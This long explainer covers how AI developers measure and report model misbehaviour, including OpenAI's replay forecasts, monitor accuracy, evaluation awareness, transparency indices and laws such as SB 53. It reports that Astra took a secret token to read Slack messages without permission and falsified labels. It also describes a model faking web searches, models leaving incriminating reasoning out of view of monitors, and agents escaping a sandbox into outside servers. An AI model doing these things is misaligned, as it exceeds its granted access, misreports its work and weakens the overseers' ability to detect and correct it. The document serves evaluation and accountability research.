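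OpenAI separately replays coding tasks from its own staff. An agent's commands may change files or reach outside systems, so another model simulates their results using a copy of the original code. In this replay, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similarly sized increase when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol, and this similarity is encouraging for the method.

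OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with Astra and flagged serious misalignment in 34 (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for Sol. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

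OpenAI considers these results most useful for judging the risk of its own internal use, so for a customer the comparison between the models is more useful than the 0.063% figure.

### How well the replays predicted real behaviour

Williams and colleagues checked forecasts for three releases in the GPT-5 series. They counted a change as large if a fault's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For prohibited content, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, while OpenAI's difficult prompts correctly predicted seven, about as many as expected by chance.

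Predicting the size of the rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the replay with a forecast that assumed the new model would behave like its predecessor. The replay was more accurate for 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. Of the 11 categories that changed a lot, it was more accurate for eight. Forecasts are most needed for these categories, but a developer doesn't know before release which ones they will be.

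The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

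The replay was better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting its frequency. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that their automated search would have caught it before release. This is only one case, and the fault was fairly common.

The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, which made it harder to adjust them to fit the outcome. They revised the forecasts after the release, but before looking at the data on real use. They later found two errors that had made their method look better, corrected both and reported the weaker results. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing forecasts that could be proved wrong, which few developers do.

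Later cards haven't repeated the full check. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that it couldn't fairly test its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the method so much. Instead it had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and compared the results with the real rates. The typical error was 1.2-fold for prohibited content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. This measures how realistic the simulation is, but not how well it predicts the behaviour of a new model, whose users may ask for different things.

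### What privacy and grading errors leave out

OpenAI can replay only conversations that its privacy rules allow it to use. Williams and colleagues used conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. A law firm that uploads contracts through an enterprise account would be excluded because of both the account type and the attachments. People may also choose temporary chats because they want to discuss something sensitive.

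Each replay tests only one reply, so it can't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over a long conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. This result may not hold for problems that develop slowly, such as emotional reliance.

Replaying past conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a replay of one million would have about a 90% chance of missing. They suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that selection. This would help only if developers already knew roughly which conversations those were.

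Grading errors matter more when the fault is rare. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 breaks a rule, and a grader catches every such reply but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag about 11, about ten of them wrongly. The estimated rate would be about 11 times the true rate, even though the grader was right 99.9% of the time.

OpenAI has found errors of this kind. GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on a test for hateful content because the grader penalised requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI allows. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused graders to wrongly mark GPT-5.5 as inventing facts. thezvi replied that a developer without time to investigate such a flaw should assume the worst. That seems a sensible rule for a release decision, but users still wouldn't know how often the model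 invents facts.

Graders can also miss misbehaviour. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 records of serious misbehaviour and found that it recognised them 97.6% of the time over repeated attempts. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI then removed each case's category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the cases as serious, although it gave 95% of all the cases at least the next rating down.

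The monitor relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore reflect poorer detection rather than better behaviour. Astra also broke fewer restrictions in OpenAI's other tests, so poorer detection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Outsiders without access to private conversations can replay public ones instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. On average, the estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. These older conversations are mostly short chats,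 so they are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it works for hours with a browser and a code editor.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They used a separate copy of the model to judge whether each record came from a test. They also checked the working model's reasoning for references to its alignment being tested and, separately, for reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

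| Material | Copy identified it as a test | Model's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Model's own reasoning considered grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

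The conventional tests were easy to spot because of cues such as exam-style questions. The replayed conversations were about as hard to identify as real ones, presumably because everything before the last reply is real. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. On SWE-Bench, grading or monitoring came up in the model's reasoning in only 29% of cases.

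Recent models mention tests more often than earlier ones. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. According to thezvi, Apollo had earlier reported 22% for GPT-5.5 and 12–17% for previous models. The difference between the two GPT-5.5 figures suggests that the choice of tests and settings also affects the rate.

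Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, shows a similar pattern. Its evaluation awareness is "much higher", according to thezvi, who says the evidence on how much this affected the results is mixed. He quotes a passage in which Argon concluded that it must not hijack a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The conclusion is right, but that reason might influence Argon less in an office where no researchers were watching.

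A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at the rate f. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the measured rate is

measured rate = (1 − a) × f

Apollo saw Astra falsify labels in 0.17% of runs. If Astra recognised 50.6% of all runs as tests and never falsified labels in those, the rate in the remaining runs would be about 0.34%, which is still low. If it recognised 99% as tests but seldom mentioned this in its reasoning, the rate in the remaining runs would be 17%. Unspoken awareness is therefore the bigger worry, and it is much harder to measure.

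OpenAI checked whether models' awareness of being evaluated had distorted its replay of coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that awareness expressed in the reasoning doesn't explain Astra's advantage, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that the reasoning didn't show.

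The gap between 9.6% and 0.76% suggests that Astra detected something artificial about the replay. OpenAI notes that several models had produced the original work, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. It puts more trust in a test in which Sol tried to pick the real record from a pair, one real and one simulated. Sol chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This result is fairly reassuring, but Astra may detect clues that Sol misses.

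OpenAI also uses another model to judge whether thoughts about grading or monitoring changed what Astra did. OpenAI acknowledges that reading the reasoning can't establish what caused the behaviour. It would be more convincing to run the same test in more and less realistic versions and see whether the model's behaviour changes. AISI is running follow-up experiments to learn how much Astra's suspicions influenced its simulated supply-chain attacks.

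Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. If Astra attacks outside systems only when it correctly recognises them as fake, AISI's results overstate the danger. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their assignments. A model that is willing to misbehave when it thinks it is in a simulation can do real harm if it is wrong.

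### Reporting after release

Developers could avoid many of these problems by reporting what their models do once people are using them. In 2025 OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that collects its models' scores on safety tests, and said it would update the page periodically. It isn't clear that OpenAI still does so. In late November 2026, the updates on its deployment safety page were cards and addenda for particular products, with none for the hub. Even an up-to-date hub would mainly show test scores, so it couldn't replace figures on real use.

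The later revisions to the Astra card also do not report how often Astra misbehaved with customers. OpenAI changed the card on 9, 22 and 29 September to clarify its alignment tests, correct scores and add new products. The company's separate transparency reports cover data requests, content moderation and child safety.

Studies of how people use AI can provide the shares of use in the invented chat-and-agent example, but not the failure rates. OpenAI has published research on what people use ChatGPT for, and Anthropic's Economic Index sorts Claude conversations by the work they involve. To combine shares of use with failure rates from its tests, a developer would have to sort its tests and usage data into the same categories.

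Some failures become visible only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses. For example, a user might complain that the assistant claimed to have sent an email that never arrived. The method presumably works less well for mistakes that users don't notice, such as a plausible but wrong drug dose.

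In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes a more regular system in which developers report on how well their models follow their model specs. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. Under OpenAI's spec, for instance, its models should never produce sexual content involving minors, and under Anthropic's equivalent, Claude should avoid drastic or irreversible actions.

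Under the proposal, each system card would include a test for every behaviour in the spec or explain why there was none. This would expose gaps that are now easy to miss. Chan points out that the card for GPT-5.3 Codex covers the destruction of data but has no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should. After release, the developer would publish results from real use in periodic reports, updates to the card or a live dashboard. It would also keep a public record of serious violations, including how it investigated them and what it changed.

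Developers would also describe how they enforce the rules. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make antisemitic comments. Testing the model with its proper instructions would not have revealed that risk, but a description of who could change the instructions might have.

Chan acknowledges several weaknesses in the idea. Outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, and even accurate scores could be hard to interpret. A rise in adherence from 95% to 98% might mean little if the developer had changed the grader. Developers might also make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones to improve their results. Publishing the old rules alongside the new ones would make such changes easier to spot.

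The replay method could supply some of the figures for these reports. OpenAI already forecasts the rates of particular faults and can measure them after release. It could publish both rates in an update to each card, along with any change in method, so that readers could judge how far to trust its next forecast. Companies that build products on these models could also report on their own rules. Chan suggests that such reports might be more useful than the model developer's, because a company that sells legal software, for example, knows better which legal questions its assistant should refuse to answer.

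## How much do the reports leave out?

Several groups of researchers have counted what developers leave out, and all found large gaps. Developers seldom publish the settings needed to repeat a test, and most reveal little about how people use a model after release. But a gap doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, because the company may have kept the result private or the researchers may have overlooked a published one.

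Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). People filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so these findings may not apply to large companies, but later counts that included those companies found some of the same gaps.

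### Social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. They also collected 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders. They checked how each report covered seven topics and scored each topic from 0 to 3:

- 0 means that the report contains no evaluation.
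- 1 means a vague mention, such as "We check for X".
- 2 means a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with little about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the test and its limits.

For environmental and financial costs, a developer could earn 1 point by naming the hardware it used, because others could estimate those costs from that.

On average, developers scored 0.77 and outsiders scored 2.64. The table shows how many of the 186 release reports had nothing on each topic.

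| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Privacy | 83% |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% |

The comparison between 0.77 and 2.64 makes developers look worse than they are. A developer gets a zero for every topic missing from its release report, while a research paper on bias is scored on bias and doesn't get a zero for leaving out electricity use. The researchers also included outside papers only if they were peer-reviewed, and a paper that didn't explain its method would have had trouble passing review.

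Leaving out the zeros makes the comparison fairer. The release reports covered 429 of a possible 1,302 topics (seven for each of 186 reports), and their average score on those was about 1.7. Developers therefore still give less detail than outsiders, but the difference is about half as large as in the headline figures.

The 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published after release. Based on the paper's quarterly figures, the 186 release reports alone average about 0.56.

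Anthropic averaged 0.51 at release, less than OpenAI (0.74), Meta (1.18) or Google (1.30). Anthropic is known for very long system cards, but they devote a lot of space to biological weapons, cyberattacks and misaligned behaviour, none of which is among the seven topics. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with AISI, METR and Apollo because these also fell outside the seven topics. A developer with a low score therefore neglected these topics but may have tested others thoroughly.

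The study also leaves out tests tied to a particular deployment. The researchers scored general-purpose models as they were before anyone built a product on them, and excluded models adapted for one use. They argue that products need context-specific tests, which the developers of the underlying models often lack the knowledge to run. This is reasonable, but a developer could therefore score 3 on every topic without publishing anything about how its model treats job applicants when a recruiter uses it.

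### Has reporting declined?

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, especially on environmental impact and bias. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent model in the study. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

Their quarterly averages are less clear. The average across all seven topics fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third, higher than in any quarter of 2024 except the first. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so a few thorough reports could have raised the average a lot. Combining the quarters into yearly averages, weighted by the number of models, gives steadier figures.

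| Year | Models | All seven topics | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The overall average halved between 2022 and 2025, but more than half of that fall came between 2022 and 2023, when the number of models more than doubled. If many of the additional models came from companies that had never reported much, the average would have fallen even if no company had changed how much it reported. The examples of Meta, Google and Anthropic are better evidence of a decline because each compares a company with its own past.

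The evidence of a decline is strongest for environmental costs. That score fell by far the most, and it didn't recover when the overall average rose in the third quarter of 2025. Its score of 0.18 that quarter was the lowest in any quarter with more than one model. The score for bias rose to 1.09 in the same quarter, so bias reporting may have started to improve. Privacy reporting hardly declined because there was so little of it to begin with.

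The researchers collected these reports between July and October 2025, so the study can't show whether the much longer system cards of 2026 cover the seven topics better.

### Settings needed to repeat a test

Even when a developer publishes a score, other people may not be able to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the settings needed to do so are missing. Several of its researchers also worked on the social impact study. The project, which is separate from the similarly named EvalCards format, gathers published results into one database and flags what is missing from each. On 4 June 2026 the database held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

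The researchers looked for only a few settings. For an ordinary benchmark, these were the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and the maximum number of tokens the model could produce. Both can change the score. For example, a model that reaches the token limit halfway through a long calculation fails a question it might otherwise have answered correctly. For agents, the researchers also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

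The results fell into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the required settings. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the plan and the limits were always missing.

The missing settings make results harder to check, but developers may not be responsible for all of the gaps. The data came from leaderboards, volunteers and software that converts the output of common testing tools. If a developer published the temperature setting in a footnote and a leaderboard copied only the score, the setting would be missing from the database.

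The paper compares developers' and outsiders' results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark in the database. The outsiders' results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. Outsiders who upload a testing tool's output automatically include many of its settings, while a score copied from a company's announcement comes without them. Developers probably report fewer settings, but the figure of zero probably also reflects how the scores reached the database.

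Ghosh and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and that any platform using the same sources would have them. This is true, but other sources might fill some of the gaps, and the researchers acknowledge that their database does not include every published result.

The paper's figure for benchmark documentation needs similar caution. The median benchmark had three of the 28 desired fields of information, or 10.7%. Most of the fields come from automatically generated descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with such a description had 93% of the information, and the rest had 11%. The median is therefore low mainly because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no generated description in the database. Some of these benchmarks may have thorough documentation elsewhere.

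### One result, field by field

A single record shows what the database can tell a reader. In April 2026 Writer, a company that develops AI models for businesses, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The main fields in the record are:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Developer | Moonshot AI |
| Tester | Writer |
| Tester's relationship to the developer | Third party |
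| Testing software | wasp, version 0.3.0 |
| Benchmark | GPQA Diamond, from a copy on Hugging Face |
| Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, where higher is better |
| Score | 0.8434 |
| Date | 18 April 2026 |

The benchmark consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The Diamond set has 198 questions, so the score means the model got 167 right.

Even this fairly complete record could mislead a reader in two ways. First, the database attaches a general description of GPQA that lists 448 questions, the size of the main set. Anyone who used that number to judge the precision of the score would think the test was more than twice as large as it was. Second, "third party" means only that Writer didn't develop the model. Writer sells its own models, so it is independent of Moonshot but may also compete with it.

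Anyone repeating the test would also need the temperature and the token limit, which the format stores with the other generation settings. These two are missing most often. For GPT-5, 202 of 213 results lacked at least one of them.

Even with every field complete, the record wouldn't tell a laboratory how often Kimi misreports a finding when it summarises a research paper.

### When two organisations test the same model

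A second test by another party is a good check on a score, but it is rare. In the database, 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

The one party is often an outsider, so the 98.2% of results are not all unchecked claims by developers. Outsiders supplied 186 of the 213 results for GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects, 383 of the 401 models had results only from outsiders, and six had results only from their developers.

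Results that come only from the developer are most common for agents, making up 15.1% of the pairs for agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. A company choosing an agent is therefore more likely to have to rely on the developer's own account of how capable it is. Cost may be part of the reason, since an agent test can require a simulated workplace and many hours of computing, while anyone with access to a model can run a set of questions.

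Ghosh and colleagues also found that different organisations often report different scores for the same model on the same metric. In 94 of 181 such comparisons (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. Those 181 are a small fraction of the more than 50,000 combinations of model and metric in the database. Nearly all the others had no second score, so the database can't show whether another organisation would get similar results. The 181 are also unlikely to be typical, since organisations tend to retest popular models on popular benchmarks.

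The paper gives a much lower rate, 7.2%, for all of the about 900 model-benchmark pairs reported by more than one party. Many of these pairs presumably lack two scores on the same metric, so they couldn't show a disagreement.

Some of the disagreements are large. One organisation reported that GPT-5 scored 84.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while another reported 98.9%. The 71-problem difference probably comes from how the two organisations set up the test. A buyer who saw only the lower score would think the model got about one problem in seven wrong, rather than about one in 90.

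Other disagreements may come from errors in matching names. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. The researchers checked samples of their software's matches and found that 98.3% were right for models but only 77.4% for benchmarks. The software can create a false disagreement by treating two benchmarks as one, or hide a real disagreement by splitting one benchmark in two.

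The threshold also does not account for chance. On a benchmark with 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 percentage points.

### How open are the companies?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their work as a whole, including the data they train on and the people who use their models. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, and their average score rose by almost ten points as they clarified or added information.

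The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The researchers rewrote most of the index, so the 17-point fall doesn't directly measure a change in transparency. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

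The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI included for the first time in the new edition. Without xAI and Midjourney, the two lowest scorers, the average would be about 45.5, which is still well below 58.

Whether a company takes part can also affect its score. In 2024 all 14 companies prepared reports for the index, often including information they hadn't published before. In 2025 only seven of the 13 did so, and the researchers searched for information about the other six themselves. Mistral, one of those six, saw its score fall by 37 points, and some of that fall may reflect its decision not to send a report.

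But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points even though it prepared a report both times. Amazon lost only two under the same new, stricter indicators, so they probably don't explain all of Meta's fall.

The testing results show how many of the 13 companies disclosed each kind of information about their main model. They are more useful to readers of system cards than the overall scores.

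| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the capability tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results showing how well its safety measures work | 3 |
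| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of safety measures | 0 |

Companies were three times as likely to publish capability results as risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. Four companies met the standard for risk tests: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google did not meet it with Gemini 2.5, whose short model card had already drawn criticism.

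The third row covers contamination, the overlap between training data and test data. None of the 12 companies adequately disclosed it, so readers can't tell how much it inflated any company's capability results.

Companies revealed even less about what happens after release. On average, they met 25% of the indicators for usage data and 29% of those for impact. The usage indicators cover how much people use a model, what they use it for, and in which countries. The impact indicators include which products rely on the model most, how many people use those products every month, and which government contracts are the largest. Six companies, including Google and Meta, scored zero on usage data.

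Without usage data, outsiders can't weight a company's test results by how common each kind of request is, so they can't estimate how often its model fails in use.

The index measures disclosure, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean that its model is the safest. The index also weights every indicator equally. A company gets the same credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk results, although the risk results matter far more to a hospital choosing an assistant.

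The scores may also be too low for companies that didn't send a report. For those six companies, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company, while the researchers found more than the agent on eight. The final reports combined both sets of findings. The researchers knew exactly what they were looking for and still overlooked information that companies had published, so the other counts, including the AI Agent Index, may also have missed some.

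The index covers the main models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and predates all the 2026 system cards.

### Chinese and American developers

Reuel and colleagues found that release reports from Chinese developers averaged 0.31 and those from American developers averaged 0.72. The gap was widest for bias, where the averages were 0.25 and 1.09. Chinese developers therefore published less on the seven topics, but they did not necessarily test less.

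Wan and colleagues found large differences among American companies too. Of the index's five risk indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI each met three, Google and Meta each met one, and xAI met none. Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek met one and Alibaba met none. DeepSeek disclosed more about the computing behind its model than any other company except IBM and Writer.

### Why developers say they don't report

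Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One person at a for-profit company said evaluations often run only if they help the product sell, if they affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The same person said the company downplayed bias because of the political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies afraid of looking bad reported nothing.

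Sensitive content gets more attention for a similar reason. One interviewee explained that business customers worry about their reputations if a chatbot produces something toxic, so companies already manage toxicity as a risk. Unequal performance between groups is less likely to embarrass them. If a chatbot understands some accents less well than others, perhaps only the people with those accents will notice, whereas an insult to a customer may end up in the news.

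Some of the obstacles are practical. Interviewees said several of the seven topics lack good tests, which take a long time to design. One person at a non-profit said the organisation didn't have enough researchers. Environmental impact depends partly on where a data centre is, and some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal the location.

These obstacles could explain why so few developers report on privacy, which has never had much coverage. They explain the lack of reporting on environmental costs less well, because developers used to report those much more often and the methods still exist. Changed incentives are a more likely explanation.

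Wan and colleagues heard other reasons from companies that declined to take part in their index. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells mainly to businesses. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

The researchers also suggest reasons for withholding information that companies might be less willing to give. Describing training data may help people who are suing the company for copyright infringement, and revealing computing power may help its competitors. IBM earned every point for data, computing and the other resources behind its model, so these disclosures are possible. However, IBM estimated the model's total cost at only $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a leading model may have more to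 lose by explaining how it built it.

Ten interviews and a few refusals can't show how common each reason is. Most of the interviewees were from Europe and North America, so their answers may not explain the gaps in China.

Outsiders can make up for some of what developers leave out. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, and many researchers have. But only the developer and its contractors know what the data labellers earned, and Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations on that topic.

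### What each count can and cannot show

| Count | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, about 32,000 Hugging Face cards, 2024 | Which sections people most often left empty on a platform open to everyone | How well large companies document their main models now |
| Reuel and colleagues, 186 release reports and 248 later sources, 2025 | Which of seven social topics developers cover, and in how much detail | Whether the tests were good, or how a model behaves in a particular product |
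| Ghosh and colleagues, about 102,000 results, June 2026 | Which settings are missing from the results in one large database, and how rarely anyone repeats a test | Whether the developer published the setting somewhere else, or how often scores would disagree if more people repeated the tests |
| Wan and colleagues, 13 companies, 2025 | What each company discloses about its data, tests, users and policies | Whether a model is safe, or exactly how much openness changed after 2024 |

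## What do laws and voluntary commitments require, and are they met?

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a transparency report with each new release. The European Union has its own documentation rules, and laws similar to California's take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. In 2025, Google and xAI both released major models and for a time published nothing about them. A developer that did this now would risk breaking the law. But none of these laws requires developers to test a general-purpose model in each use they advertise. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether developers comply, because much of the detail stays inside the company or goes only to regulators.

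### California's release report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties fall on "large" developers, who, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

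Under the text of the law, reprinted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, every frontier developer must publish:

- its website address
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It must also publish that framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

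The item on third parties requires only disclosure, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider took part. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that in July 2025 California's legislators added a requirement to use outside evaluators, then removed it from the final bill.

The report is due by the time the developer deploys the model. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that deployment means making the model available to a third party, so even a restricted release can require a report. A model that only the company's own staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, needs no public report.

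A system card or model card that contains the required information satisfies the law, so developers don't have to write a new document. The basic list and the risk summaries are separate requirements, so a developer can apparently name the intended uses in a short card and give the risk results in a long report, as Google did for Argon, without explaining how the results relate to the uses.

### Does the law require a test for each use?

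SB 53 doesn't require the test results in a developer's transparency report to cover the intended uses listed in the same report. For example, a large developer could list tutoring, coding and summarising medical notes as intended uses, report that the model gives little help with biological weapons, and comply without testing any medical summaries. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million wouldn't have to publish any test results.

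Use-specific tests could become compulsory indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so it would have to test every advertised use if it promised to in that framework. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, which might one day require such tests. But the framework concerns catastrophic risk, so while it might lead a developer to test a cyber defence product more thoroughly, it is unlikely to lead one to test tutoring.

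The ban on false statements is similarly narrow. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, it also covers such statements about following their own frameworks. Statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. A company that exaggerated its model's skill at bookkeeping wouldn't break this part of the law, although it might break ordinary consumer protection law.

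Drawing the line here is reasonable, since legislators can define a catastrophe much more easily than they can list everything people do with a chatbot. But an insurer that wants a model to read claims letters gets only a statement that the model is intended for such work, along with evidence about catastrophic risks.

### What California's officials receive

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. The public doesn't see them.

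Frontier developers must also tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a safety evaluation. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report this to anyone, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The duty covers incidents that injure or kill somebody or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

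From 2027, the office will publish annual summaries of the incidents reported to it, without naming the developers. A company choosing between two AI agents won't be able to tell from these summaries which developer lost control of its model.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act divides documentation more clearly by audience. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, who can ask to see it. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training content, which doesn't include test results.

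A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Most of the largest Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code includes a Model Documentation Form with entries on the model's design, training data, energy use, intended uses and acceptable use policy. The form marks each entry as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require them to.

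Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers who signed the safety chapter send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which justifies the decision to release the model and describes how they expect people to use it and how its available versions differ.

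The report must also give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Staufer and colleagues found no such conditions in any of the 20 evaluation reports they scored. This information would be very useful to a customer who adds tools to a model, but the full report goes to the regulator. The developer publishes a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

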